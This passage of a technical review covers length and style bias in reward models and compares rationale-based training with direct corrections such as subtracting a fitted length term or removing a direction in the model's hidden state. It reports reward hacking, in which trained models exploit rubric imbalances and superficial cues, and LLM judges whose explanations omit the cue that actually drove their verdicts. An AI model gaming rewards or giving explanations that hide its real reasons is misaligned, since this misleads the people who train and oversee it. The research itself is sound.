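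This is the study's best control for the human content of the rationales, because even the version with no critiques uses the same system of key points and rewards. But a much stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, converts each human critique into key points and labels examples for the helper, so more human critiques also mean more help from that model. The researchers measured accuracy on HelpSteer3, the average over the seven benchmarks and the quality of the critiques. They did not measure how the preference for length or formatting changed with the number of critiques, which would have been the most informative result for judging whether training on explanations reduces these biases.

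### Fewer reasons about style

Wang, Liu and colleagues examined how often reward models give style as a reason. DeepSeek-R1 checked each reason for several flaws, including whether it concerned only format, length or tone. Label-only training made such reasons substantially more common, while RC-GRPO kept them close to the level of the untrained model. Praise for one answer with no comparison to the other rose from 18% to 62% under label-only training and fell to 0.05% under RC-GRPO.

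These changes show that the label-only model learned to justify its choices superficially, but they are weaker evidence about how it made those choices. RC-GRPO rewards only reasons that match the specific errors extracted from human critiques, so other reasons should become rarer whatever determines the verdict. When the researchers rewarded the reasons but not the verdict, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. A reward model can evidently learn to write good reasons without basing its verdicts on them, as some of Con-J's judgments also suggest.

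*R-Align* uses a stricter reward. A judgment earns 1 if its verdict is correct and a second model finds that its critique identifies the decisive factors in a reference, and 0 otherwise. In one example, about a user who froze during a presentation, a reward model prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but its reason is that the sympathetic answer has a bulleted list. This judgment would earn 0, as would one that called an answer "more detailed" when the reference names a specific error.

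For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references from the annotators' comments. For the other training pairs, it had only the label to work from, so *R-Align* partly tests training on machine-written reasons. *R-Align* compares its method with label-only training that uses the same base models, data and settings.

| Reward model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
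| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, label-only | 72.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, *R-Align* | 73.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, label-only | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, *R-Align* | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Training on human critiques hardly changed accuracy compared with label-only training, but it reduced the share of unsound reasons by 10 to 18 percentage points. That share may matter when a language model is trained against the reward model. In one comparison, RRM-32B and the untrained Qwen3-14B had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, but 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons. The language model trained against RRM-32B kept earning higher rewards while its benchmark results got worse. The researchers suspect that it learned to exploit superficial cues, but they don't identify which ones.

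### What the trained language models write

Each of the four groups also used its reward models to train language models. Li and colleagues started every run from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and varied only the reward model, which was always a trained version of Gemma3-12B.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Instructions followed (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.63% | 84.84% |
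| Label-only GRPO | 40.54% | 83.73% |
| RC-GRPO | 40.21% | 83.55% |
| RM-NLHF | 40.43% | 84.10% |
| EnGRICH | 42.80% | 87.06% |

After the correction for length, EnGRICH scores 2.3 points higher than label-only GRPO on AlpacaEval, so the judge's preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain all of the advantage. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow verifiable instructions, training with the label-only reward model made the language model slightly worse, while training with EnGRICH improved it. These results support the claim that EnGRICH judges quality better, but they do not show how it treats length, because the correction applies to AlpacaEval's judge and the researchers report no average output lengths.

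Li and colleagues report that the reward models' own judgments were of comparable length across methods. Rewarding a model for good critiques can encourage long ones. When Wang and colleagues scored critiques only by how many of the human points they covered, their reward model produced more and more critiques to cover everything, and its accuracy fell. With F1 scores and longer training, it began repeating the same critique. The researchers stopped this by changing the scoring prompt to check for repetition.

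*R-Align* limits the length of the trained language model's answers, whichever reward model is used. An answer counts as a loss if it is more than 60% longer than a short reference answer, or more than 40% longer than a long one. Under this rule, language models trained with the *R-Align* reward models scored higher on average across eight benchmarks than those trained with label-only ones, 59.7 against 57.6 with the 8-billion-parameter reward model and 61.7 against 59.4 with the larger one. The limit makes it less likely that these gains came from longer answers, but it also hides any difference in how strongly the reward models would have encouraged length.

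Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about length. They trained two reward models with the same settings, one with RM-NLHF and one with labels only, and used each to train a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter language model for 100 steps. The language model trained with RM-NLHF wrote shorter answers. It also won 52% of direct comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four judges, and won more often than it lost with every judge. If those judges preferred longer answers, as many do, their bias would have lowered its win rate.

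Unlike the DPO experiment by Just and colleagues, this comparison uses a separate reward model, and both versions of that model write critiques, so the shorter outputs are more likely to reflect a difference in how the two versions score answers. That difference could be a weaker preference for length, but a reward model that has learned to detect irrelevant or incorrect material would also discourage long answers, even if it still scored the longer of two equally good answers higher. Scoring padded and truncated versions of the same answers with both reward models would distinguish these explanations.

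## When the reasons themselves praise thoroughness

Written reasons can also strengthen length bias, especially when a language model writes them after seeing the label. Just and colleagues had a small model write two rationales for the same pair of answers about the kidneys, and both times it was told which answer had won. In one rationale, it criticized the rejected answer for "excessive detail". In the other, it praised the chosen answer for explaining the kidneys' hormones, such as renin, in detail and criticized the rejected answer for not naming any. The rejected answer can't both be excessively detailed and mention only that the kidneys secrete hormones, so at least one rationale describes it wrongly. Although the label is the same, the first rationale teaches a model to prefer less detail and the second teaches it to prefer more.

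In one example, Con-J compared two answers to the question of what date fell 30 days before August 12, 2021. The first answer was July 13 and the second was July 12. Con-J chose the first because it "offers a detailed reasoning process" and subtracts correctly. Ye and colleagues list this verdict as wrong because July 12 is labeled as the better answer. But 12 days before August 12 is July 31, and 18 days before that is July 13, so the label was wrong, even though a second annotator had checked each label.

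The praise for detail is still undeserved, because the first answer shows no subtraction. It repeats the date given in the question and states its result twice, so Con-J's rationale praises repetition as reasoning. The wrong label would cause a different problem in training. Con-J's hints would prompt the model to explain why July 12 is the better answer, and about the only thing in its favor is that it is shorter.

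### Why a known label leads to reasons about length

A model that is shown which answer won and must explain why has to name a difference that favors the winner. Seeing which answer is longer takes no knowledge of the subject, unlike finding a factual error. Length can also justify either result, because a long answer can be "more comprehensive" and a short one "less verbose". Both phrases are among the reasons that *Language Model Council* (2024) collected for preferences on highly subjective tasks. They tended not to occur together (a correlation of −0.28), while "less verbose" and "more succinct" often did (0.65). This pattern would be expected if writers chose whichever phrase suited the winner, but also if they described the answers accurately.

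Language models also report differences where people notice none. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare pairs of speech recordings on five qualities, such as timing and pronunciation, and to explain its verdicts. Human listeners called 55.1% of the comparisons a tie, but Gemini only 19.8%, and some of its explanations made claims that the audio did not support. Gemini was not given a verdict to justify, and a model that is told which answer won has even less reason to report that the two are equal.

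Indirect evidence also suggests that a stated verdict influences how a model reads the material. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that review the work of AI agents. Stating a conclusion as fact changed their verdicts far more than asking them to check for it, and the effect was largest when the claim was attributed to a domain expert. A prompt that gives the human label and asks for an explanation also presents a conclusion as fact, so it may have a similar effect on rationales.

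### A worked audit

An audit of the rationales can show whether they favor length more strongly than the labels do. The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 preference pairs for which a model wrote rationales after seeing the labels.

| | Pairs | Rationale praises detail | Rationale praises concision | Rationale mentions neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer chosen | 650 | 390 | 0 | 260 |
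| Shorter answer chosen | 350 | 0 | 70 | 280 |

The labels favor the longer answer 65% of the time. Of the 460 rationales that mention length or detail, 390 favor the longer answer, which is 85%. In odds, the calculation is

$$\frac{390}{70} = \frac{650}{350} \times \frac{0.60}{0.20}$$

The first factor on the right is the imbalance in the labels. The second is the ratio of how often the writer mentions length when the longer answer won (60%) to how often they mention it when the shorter one won (20%). If the two rates were equal, the length-related rationales would favor the longer answer 65% of the time, the same as the labels. The rationales are more one-sided than the labels only because this writer praises detail three times as readily as concision.

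Suppose a generative reward model learns to write such rationales and then compares two equally good answers. If it gives a reason related to length and follows the pattern in its training data, it will choose the longer answer about 85% of the time. A model that had learned only the imbalance in the labels would choose it about 65% of the time. Training on these rationales could therefore make the bias worse, even though every rationale agrees with its label.

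### How often human reasons mention length

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) counted what people mention when they explain their preferences. It searched about 6,600 written justifications for keywords, then used a language model to classify each one.

| Topic | Share found by keywords | Share found by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
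| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Length or detail | 4.0% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |

Almost a quarter of the justifications discuss length or detail, by the higher count. That may still be too low for an audit of length bias, because the researchers counted words such as "complete" and "informative" under correctness. The figures also cannot show whether the preference for length is stronger in human reasons than in the labels, because they combine praise for long answers with praise for short ones and do not record which answer was longer.

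Only 0.3% of the justifications mention how authoritative or assertive an answer sounds, so training on justifications like these would give a reward model almost no explicit guidance about confident tone. If annotators favor confident answers, that preference would appear only in their labels.

Under the annotation guidelines, annotators were to penalize unnecessary verbosity and choose the shorter answer when two were otherwise tied, but also to prefer better formatting when the prompt did not ask for a particular format. The paper prints four example judgments from the guidelines, and in two of them the justification credits the longer answer with additional information. One of these, about photosynthesis, also cites the answer's style and formatting.

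### Rubrics that reward completeness

Some developers turn reasons directly into a reward. For each prompt, they write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a language model called a verifier decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics show what can happen when most of the reasons behind a reward favor more content, although they are not rationales for a particular preference.

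In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way on medical and scientific questions. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that forbid something or require the verifier to check whether a claim is true carried 8.6%.

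Suppose a rubric has nine criteria that ask for content and one that forbids irrelevant material, all with equal weight. A short answer that meets three of the nine and contains nothing irrelevant earns 0.4. A longer version that meets two more of them but adds irrelevant material earns 0.5. The model is rewarded more for the longer version even if a reader would find it worse.

The trained model changed in much the same way. Three frontier models compared its medical answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows.

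| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Any preference the three judges have for length would have helped the trained model, which makes their verdict against it more convincing.

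These results come from the better of two verifiers, whose decisions usually matched the reference judges', so errors in applying the rubric probably don't explain most of the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the imbalance in the criteria caused it. Answers that met more of the content criteria tended to be longer, while the other criteria showed no such link. But they acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they did not train a model on a rebalanced rubric. They also trained each version only once.

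*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring answers on a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the model cannot rely on a fixed template. This may make rubrics harder to exploit, but a random selection has, on average, the same mix of criteria as the full rubric, so it would still mostly reward adding content.

### Reasons that leave out the real cue

An audit of what rationales mention can miss a bias entirely. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), by Huo, Mehta and colleagues, who also developed *SpeechCritic*, reports tests of existing speech judges, some of them trained reward models. In one test, the same synthetic voice read 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one concise and one more richly worded. With ties counted as half, five judges preferred the richer wording 71% of the time. Human listeners, who heard 18 of the pairs, preferred it 55% of the time, which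 was not clearly different from chance.

Duration did not explain the preference. When the researchers added silence to the concise recording to make it as long as the richer one, the judges chose the padded version over the original only 41% of the time. Repeating the concise sentence raised this to 46%. The judges evidently responded to the wording, as did the image judges studied by Zou and colleagues, who favored informative answers even at equal length.

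At most a few percent of the judges' explanations used words that referred to the richer content, while general terms such as "naturalness" and "clarity" were common. A word search cannot show what determined a verdict, and "clarity" may have referred to the richer wording. But a developer who read these explanations would not have discovered the preference for richer content.

Text judges' explanations leave out other cues too. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose a given answer by 30 percentage points, on average in favor of the newer date, yet none of its explanations mentioned the date. On creative writing, the change was 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku,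 and its explanations didn't mention the label either. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), also found that explanations never mentioned such labels.

Mentioning the cue did not prevent the bias. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations on the factual questions, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. These experiments tested labels attached to the answers, not length, but they suggest that a model may still favor a longer answer even after writing "this answer is longer".

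Detailed explanations can also mislead people. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo and colleagues compared two trained judges whose explanations averaged 488 and 322 tokens. Listeners preferred the longer explanations more often, and many said these seemed better supported by evidence. This preference appeared mainly when at least one of the detailed verdicts was wrong or both judges had picked the wrong overall winner. The judge with the longer explanations was slightly more accurate about the overall winner (73.8% against 71.7%) but agreed less with listeners on the five individual qualities. Developers who chose training rationales by how convincing they seem could therefore favor long explanations of wrong verdicts.

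### When detail is the right reason

Praise for detail is often justified. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) compared 50 justifications by subject experts with 50 by the crowdworkers who labeled the WebGPT data. The experts cited completeness about twice as often, probably because it takes knowledge of the subject to notice what an answer leaves out. The comparison is rough because the two groups judged different questions. Singhal and colleagues' reward model learned its strong preference for length from the crowdworkers' labels, so those labels were evidently tied to length even though the crowdworkers cited completeness less often.

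Extra text can also make an answer correct. *HelpSteer2-Preference* tested several 2024 models on how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Most replied in a sentence that there were two. The only model that got it right listed all ten letters and counted three. If a rationale praised this answer for showing its work, the reason would be a good one.

Whether detail helps depends on the prompt. Under the rating guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators judge length by what the prompt calls for, so answers of the same length can be verbose for one prompt and succinct for another. Both repetition and useful detail can make an answer verbose, which keeps the length rating separate from the quality rating. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4's preference for longer answers also varied from one creative prompt to another.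 Removing every mention of detail from the rationales would therefore discard good reasons along with empty ones. In the kidney example, the hormones' names are a good reason to prefer an answer if the user asked which hormones the kidneys secrete, but not if the user only asked which organ secretes them.

### Ways to write better rationales

One remedy is to hide the label from the model that writes the rationales, so that it has to choose the better answer itself instead of justifying a given choice. The main evidence on how this affects accuracy comes from Con-J, which became much less accurate on mathematics and creative writing without hints that reveal the label. On code, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, which was not significant. These results measure accuracy on ordinary data, so they don't show whether the rationales written without hints were less biased.

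Hiding the label also does not help much if developers later use it to decide which rationales to keep. Suppose a writer that cannot see the labels chooses the longer answer for its detail in 300 pairs, and the labels favor the longer answer in 65% of them. The filter keeps 195 rationales that praise detail and discards the 105 that led to a wrong verdict. A model that imitates the remaining rationales is trained only on cases where praising detail led to the correct verdict. Con-J's method is better here because it can use the discarded rationales as negative examples.

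*SpeechCritic* suggests giving the writer evidence instead of the label. Huo and colleagues used 315 human-labeled comparisons to find which acoustic measurements predicted human judgments. They then gave Gemini these predictions as hints it could reject. Gemini's agreement with listeners on the individual qualities rose by 6.3 points, and its rate of ties moved closer to theirs, but its accuracy in picking the overall winner did not detectably change. For text, the equivalent evidence might be the results of fact checks or code tests.

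Another remedy is to require every rationale to name a difference in content that someone can check. "Names renin, which the other answer omits" would qualify, but "more detailed" would not. The HelpSteer3 experiments offer some support, since rewarding reasons that match specific human points kept reasons about style from becoming more common. However, a small test in *SpeechCritic* suggests that the reasons may not need their own reward. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only verdicts, listeners found the judge's explanations better grounded in the audio in 11 of 28 comparisons and worse in one.

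The check must also be reliable. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier for medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error with both verifiers was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. Even a perfect check would not remove length bias if it only tested whether something was present. The rationales would also have to identify errors and irrelevant material, including in the longer answer.

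Developers could instead balance or remove the reasons about length. In the invented audit, keeping only 70 of the 390 rationales that praise detail would match the 70 that praise concision. But if the other 320 pairs stayed in the data without rationales, the longer answer would still win in 65% of pairs. Dropping all 460 pairs with length-related rationales would leave 260 pairs in which the longer answer won and 280 in which the shorter one did, or 48% and 52%. This would nearly balance the labels, but it would discard almost half the data, including any pairs in which detail was the right reason.

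These rationales are also hard to find. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the keyword search found only about a sixth as many justifications that discuss length as the language model did. Removing words about length also does not remove a preference for length that the writer expresses as "clarity" or "helpfulness". Just and colleagues saw shorter outputs when the rationales mentioned conciseness, but that does not show that balanced rationales would remove the bias.

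The most direct way to test the reasons is to reverse the lengths. Researchers could shorten the chosen answer without removing the facts that made it better, pad the rejected one, and ask for a new rationale. If the original reason was that the chosen answer names the right hormone, it should still apply. If the stated reason changes from the answer's detail to its concision, the reasons are being fitted to the label. Con-J's reversed test checked the reward model's verdicts in a similar way, but not whether its reasons changed.

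An easier version keeps the answers as they are and reverses the label. Con-J already uses hints to generate an argument for each answer in every pair. Researchers could count the pairs in which the model praises the longer answer for its detail when told that answer is better, and the shorter one for its concision when told the opposite. Neither reason helps to decide which answer is better in such a pair, because the model gives whichever reason fits the label.

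## Label-only reward models with direct corrections for length and style

Developers can also reduce length and style bias without rationales, by changing the preference pairs, the scores or the model's internal representation. Rationale supervision should be compared with these methods, which usually take fewer resources. Several remove most of the measured length bias, but they can also overcorrect and make a reward model penalize correct answers for being long.

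### Rewriting the training pairs

One approach is to add preference pairs in which length and content vary separately. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) does this in four steps. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B.

1. The researchers create several versions of A at B's length and several of B at A's length, mainly by cutting or adding filler and repetition. A classifier checks that the meaning has not changed.
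2. They compare each new version with the other original answer. If the model's preference reverses in more than half of the comparisons, they count the pair as length-biased. With three versions of each answer, four reversals out of six are enough.
3. For a biased pair, they add the shortened A and the original B to the training data, with B labeled as better.
4. They also add pairs of equal length in which one answer has worse content, such as A and a version of A with details removed.

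They report that the retrained reward model depends less on length and that language models trained against it write more concisely. But the third step is questionable because the new label comes from the biased reward model. Suppose people preferred A for a correct fact that the reward model cannot detect. The shortened A still contains the fact, but the reward model now scores B higher, so the added pair trains it to favor B.

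### Subtracting a fitted length term

A developer can instead leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per character. A more flexible one, locally weighted regression, treats each score as the sum of quality and a term that depends only on length. It estimates that term from the scores of answers with similar lengths, then subtracts it:

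$$r_{\text{corrected}}(y) = r(y) - \hat{b}(\ell_y)$$

Suppose answers of about 200 words score 3.0 on average and answers of about 400 words score 4.0. Subtracting these averages corrects a 200-word answer's score from 3.5 to 0.5 and a 400-word answer's score from 4.2 to 0.2, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* tests both corrections on two small scalar models using RM-Bench. The last column gives the weight on style, calculated as before from the log-odds of easy and hard accuracy.

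| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Weight on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 1.02 |
| GRM | fixed penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 0.80 |
| GRM | fitted term | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 0.06 |
| FsfairX | none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 1.02 |
| FsfairX | fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 0.58 |
| FsfairX | fitted term | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −0.50 |

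For GRM, the fitted term removes almost all of the preference for style and lowers normal accuracy by about one point. The remaining style weight is lower than that of any RM-R1 model in the earlier comparison. The same method overcorrects FsfairX, which now prefers the plainer answer. Its hard accuracy of 80.1% is higher than the best RM-R1 model's 76.7%, but much of that score comes from the new bias.

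The regression can overcorrect because it attributes to length anything that tends to accompany it, including quality. It can also overcorrect because it pools answers to different prompts. Suppose essay prompts get long answers with high scores and factual questions get short answers with low scores, but length doesn't affect the score among answers to the same prompt. A curve fitted to all the answers still rises with length, so subtracting it penalizes the longer of two essays written for the same prompt.

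*One Bias After Another* tested the fitted length correction on five reward models, each scoring 64 answers per AlpacaEval prompt. Across all answers, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation became negative for all four newer models. On school mathematics, the correction instead introduced a preference for longer solutions. With it, AllenAI-Llama-8B picked a correct solution for 67.9% of problems, down from 71.5%.

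Zhao and colleagues fit the length term during training. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from length alone. They then alternate between training the two models. The reward model is trained on the preference labels, with a penalty for correlation between its scores and the network's predictions. The table shows accuracy on the dialogue test data, split by which answer was longer.

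| Base model | Training | Chosen answer longer | Rejected answer longer | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 0.19 |
| Gemma2-9B | ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 0.77 |
| Gemma2-9B | corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 0.06 |

These reductions are similar to the one in the Con-J experiment, where rationales lowered the weight from 0.85 to 0.20. But in that experiment the evidence from quality also fell, from 0.74 to 0.55. By the same calculation, it went from 0.85 to 0.84 for Qwen and from 0.67 to 0.74 for Gemma. The comparison is loose because Con-J learned from mathematics pairs with a planted cue, whereas Zhao and colleagues used ordinary human preferences. Still, a label-only model can evidently lose most of its length bias without judging quality any worse.

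When Qwen2.5-7B was trained by direct preference optimization on the reward model's labels, the correction also reduced its average answer length from 254 tokens to 174 and raised its length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a related method called causal regularization. They sort answers into groups by length and add a penalty when the distribution of rewards differs between groups. This penalizes an accurate reward model if long answers are better on the whole, so a second version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. They report that the method reduces biases including those toward long answers and toward agreeing with the user.

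### Removing a direction from the model's representation

Before a scalar reward model produces a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. *One Bias After Another* looks for a direction in this space that corresponds to length and removes it. The researchers take the hidden states for verbose and concise correct solutions to the same mathematics problems, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the direction $p$. They then replace every hidden state with

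$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

and let the final layer score $h'$ as usual. If that layer multiplies the hidden state by weights $v$, the edit removes $(p \cdot h)(v \cdot p)$ from the score. Suppose $p \cdot h$ is 4 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one, and $v \cdot p$ is −0.5. Before the edit, verbosity costs the longer answer 1.5 points relative to the shorter one. After it, that difference is gone.

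The researchers measured how often each reward model prefers a correct solution to an incorrect one of ordinary length. AllenAI-Llama-8B is the model listed earlier as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before | After | Verbose correct solution, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
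| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

The DeBERTa model shows the usual preference for long answers. It cannot distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its accuracy falls to about chance when the length direction is removed. The four newer models prefer short answers on these questions, which the researchers attribute to efforts to remove length bias from the training data. Some of the lower accuracy on verbose solutions could also come from mistakes that the language model may have introduced when it expanded them.

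Pushing further toward brevity, whether through length penalties or rationales, could therefore make some current reward models worse. Just and colleagues' general rationales, with their repeated criticism of excess detail, might help a model like DeBERTa but harm one like AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics.

On RewardBench 2, a broader test set, however, the newer models' rewards still correlate positively with length, at 0.27 to 0.47. Removing the direction raised the correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B from 0.37 to 0.44. The researchers see this as correcting an excessive penalty, but the same change would be harmful on prompts where the model already favors long answers too much.

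The edit had little effect on general performance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

The same method works on hedging, for which rationale experiments provide little evidence. Hedging the correct answer originally lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on average. After the researchers removed the corresponding direction, it changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. Skywork-Llama-8B's preference between plain and hedged answers also came to depend partly on whether it had answered the question correctly. On MMLU questions it had got right, it preferred the plain version of the correct answer 65% of the time, down from almost always. On those it had got wrong, it preferred the plain version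 34% of the time.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* instead edits individual neurons at inference time. It finds neurons whose activity correlates with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt, then sets their activity to its median value. The edit affects fewer than 2% of neurons and barely changes RM-Bench scores. The best result came from using the edited GRM to label training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, slightly above the 40.6% achieved with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The answers were as long as before, so the gain did not come from shorter answers.

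### A length penalty that increased confidence

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with group relative policy optimization, using the newer Llama-based Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, where the model must write its own answer, but did not change on multiple-choice MMLU questions. Stated confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

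The length penalty probably discourages hedging because hedges make answers longer. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens long, so the largest penalty subtracts about 0.7 points for it. The reward model already scores hedged answers lower, so dropping the phrase raises the reward in two ways. This could explain the rise in confidence, but probably not the 15-point fall in accuracy. The shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that helped the model find the right answer.

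Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, did not change significantly. It could plausibly have grown too, because a preference for brevity might favor agreement in some settings. Lamparth and colleagues separately analyzed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. They found that answers taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

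The experiment used a fixed length penalty that was not fitted to how much the reward model favored length. This reward model already seems to penalize verbose solutions in mathematics, so the penalty may have been too large. The experiment shows that a length correction can do serious harm, but a carefully fitted one might do less.

Correcting for length does not always increase other biases. Gemma-2-9B trained with labels from GRM averaged 0.50 exclamation marks per answer. The fixed length penalty raised this to 0.66 and the fitted term raised it to 0.62, but both corrections reduced bold text. With FsfairX, neither correction increased exclamation marks.

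### BiasReducer: different corrections for different data

*BiasReducer* tries to correct biases involving seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each attribute, the researchers use measurements and controlled rewrites to find a direction in the hidden state, then reduce the final layer's weight along it. They choose the strength of the reduction that changes the scores most while keeping any loss of accuracy on validation data within a set limit. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect the rewards and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the highest-ranked edits. This step requires the answers and their scores but not the preference labels.

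The table gives average accuracy for five scalar reward models. Arena-StyleConflict is the set of Chatbot Arena pairs in which people rejected the longer answer.

| Method | RM-Bench hard pairs | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Further training on general augmented pairs | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| Further training on pairs rewritten for specific attributes | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
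| *BiasReducer*, one edit | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| *BiasReducer*, several edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

On average, the edits improved accuracy more than further training on augmented data did. The largest gain was for a Mistral-based reward model, whose accuracy on the Arena pairs rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. The comparison slightly favors *BiasReducer* because it uses the unlabeled test answers to select its edits.

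The bias is smaller but probably not gone. An unbiased model that can judge quality should score above 50% on the Arena pairs, and the average barely reaches that. On the hard chat pairs in RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 26% to 45%, still below chance. The results leave out easy and normal accuracy, so they can't show whether any of the models now favor plain answers too much, as FsfairX did with the fitted term. If the four subjects count equally, average hard accuracy rises from 46.0% to 56.6%, below the weakest RM-R1 model's 59.7%, though the base models differ.

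The researchers also trained two language models against the Mistral-based reward model, before and after editing.

| Language model | Reward model | Average words | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none (starting model) | 274 | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | original | 331 | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | edited | 285 | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
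| Llama-3.2-3B | none (starting model) | 301 | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | original | 318 | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | edited | 291 | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

The edited reward model led to shorter, less sycophantic answers of similar or better quality, as rated by Claude Sonnet 5. This is a better result than the fixed length penalty produced, but the published measures do not include stated confidence, the bias that grew in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

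### Cost and coverage compared with rationales

Direct corrections need much less data and computation than training on explanations. For AlpacaEval, *One Bias After Another* found a length direction from answers to 293 prompts, using only the longest and shortest answers to each and no human labels. *BiasReducer* needs more preparation, including 53,678 existing preference pairs to learn its directions, but it can then reuse the edits. With 100 unlabeled examples per subset, it chose the same edits as with the full data in 89% of trials. Neither method makes the reward model generate extra text when scoring. EnGRICH, by contrast, used 12,000 human critiques and help from a much stronger model, and its reward models must write a critique before every verdict.

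The main limitation of direct corrections is that someone has to identify the bias first, and some biases are hard to isolate. When the researchers removed a direction for agreeing with the user, AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted 36% of wrong suggestions instead of 50% on MMLU questions it could answer. But on questions it had got wrong, it accepted only 37% of correct suggestions instead of 83%. A rationale that explains the actual error could in principle help with biases nobody has identified, but Con-J's neutral rationales and the explanations that never mention the real cue show that this is not guaranteed.

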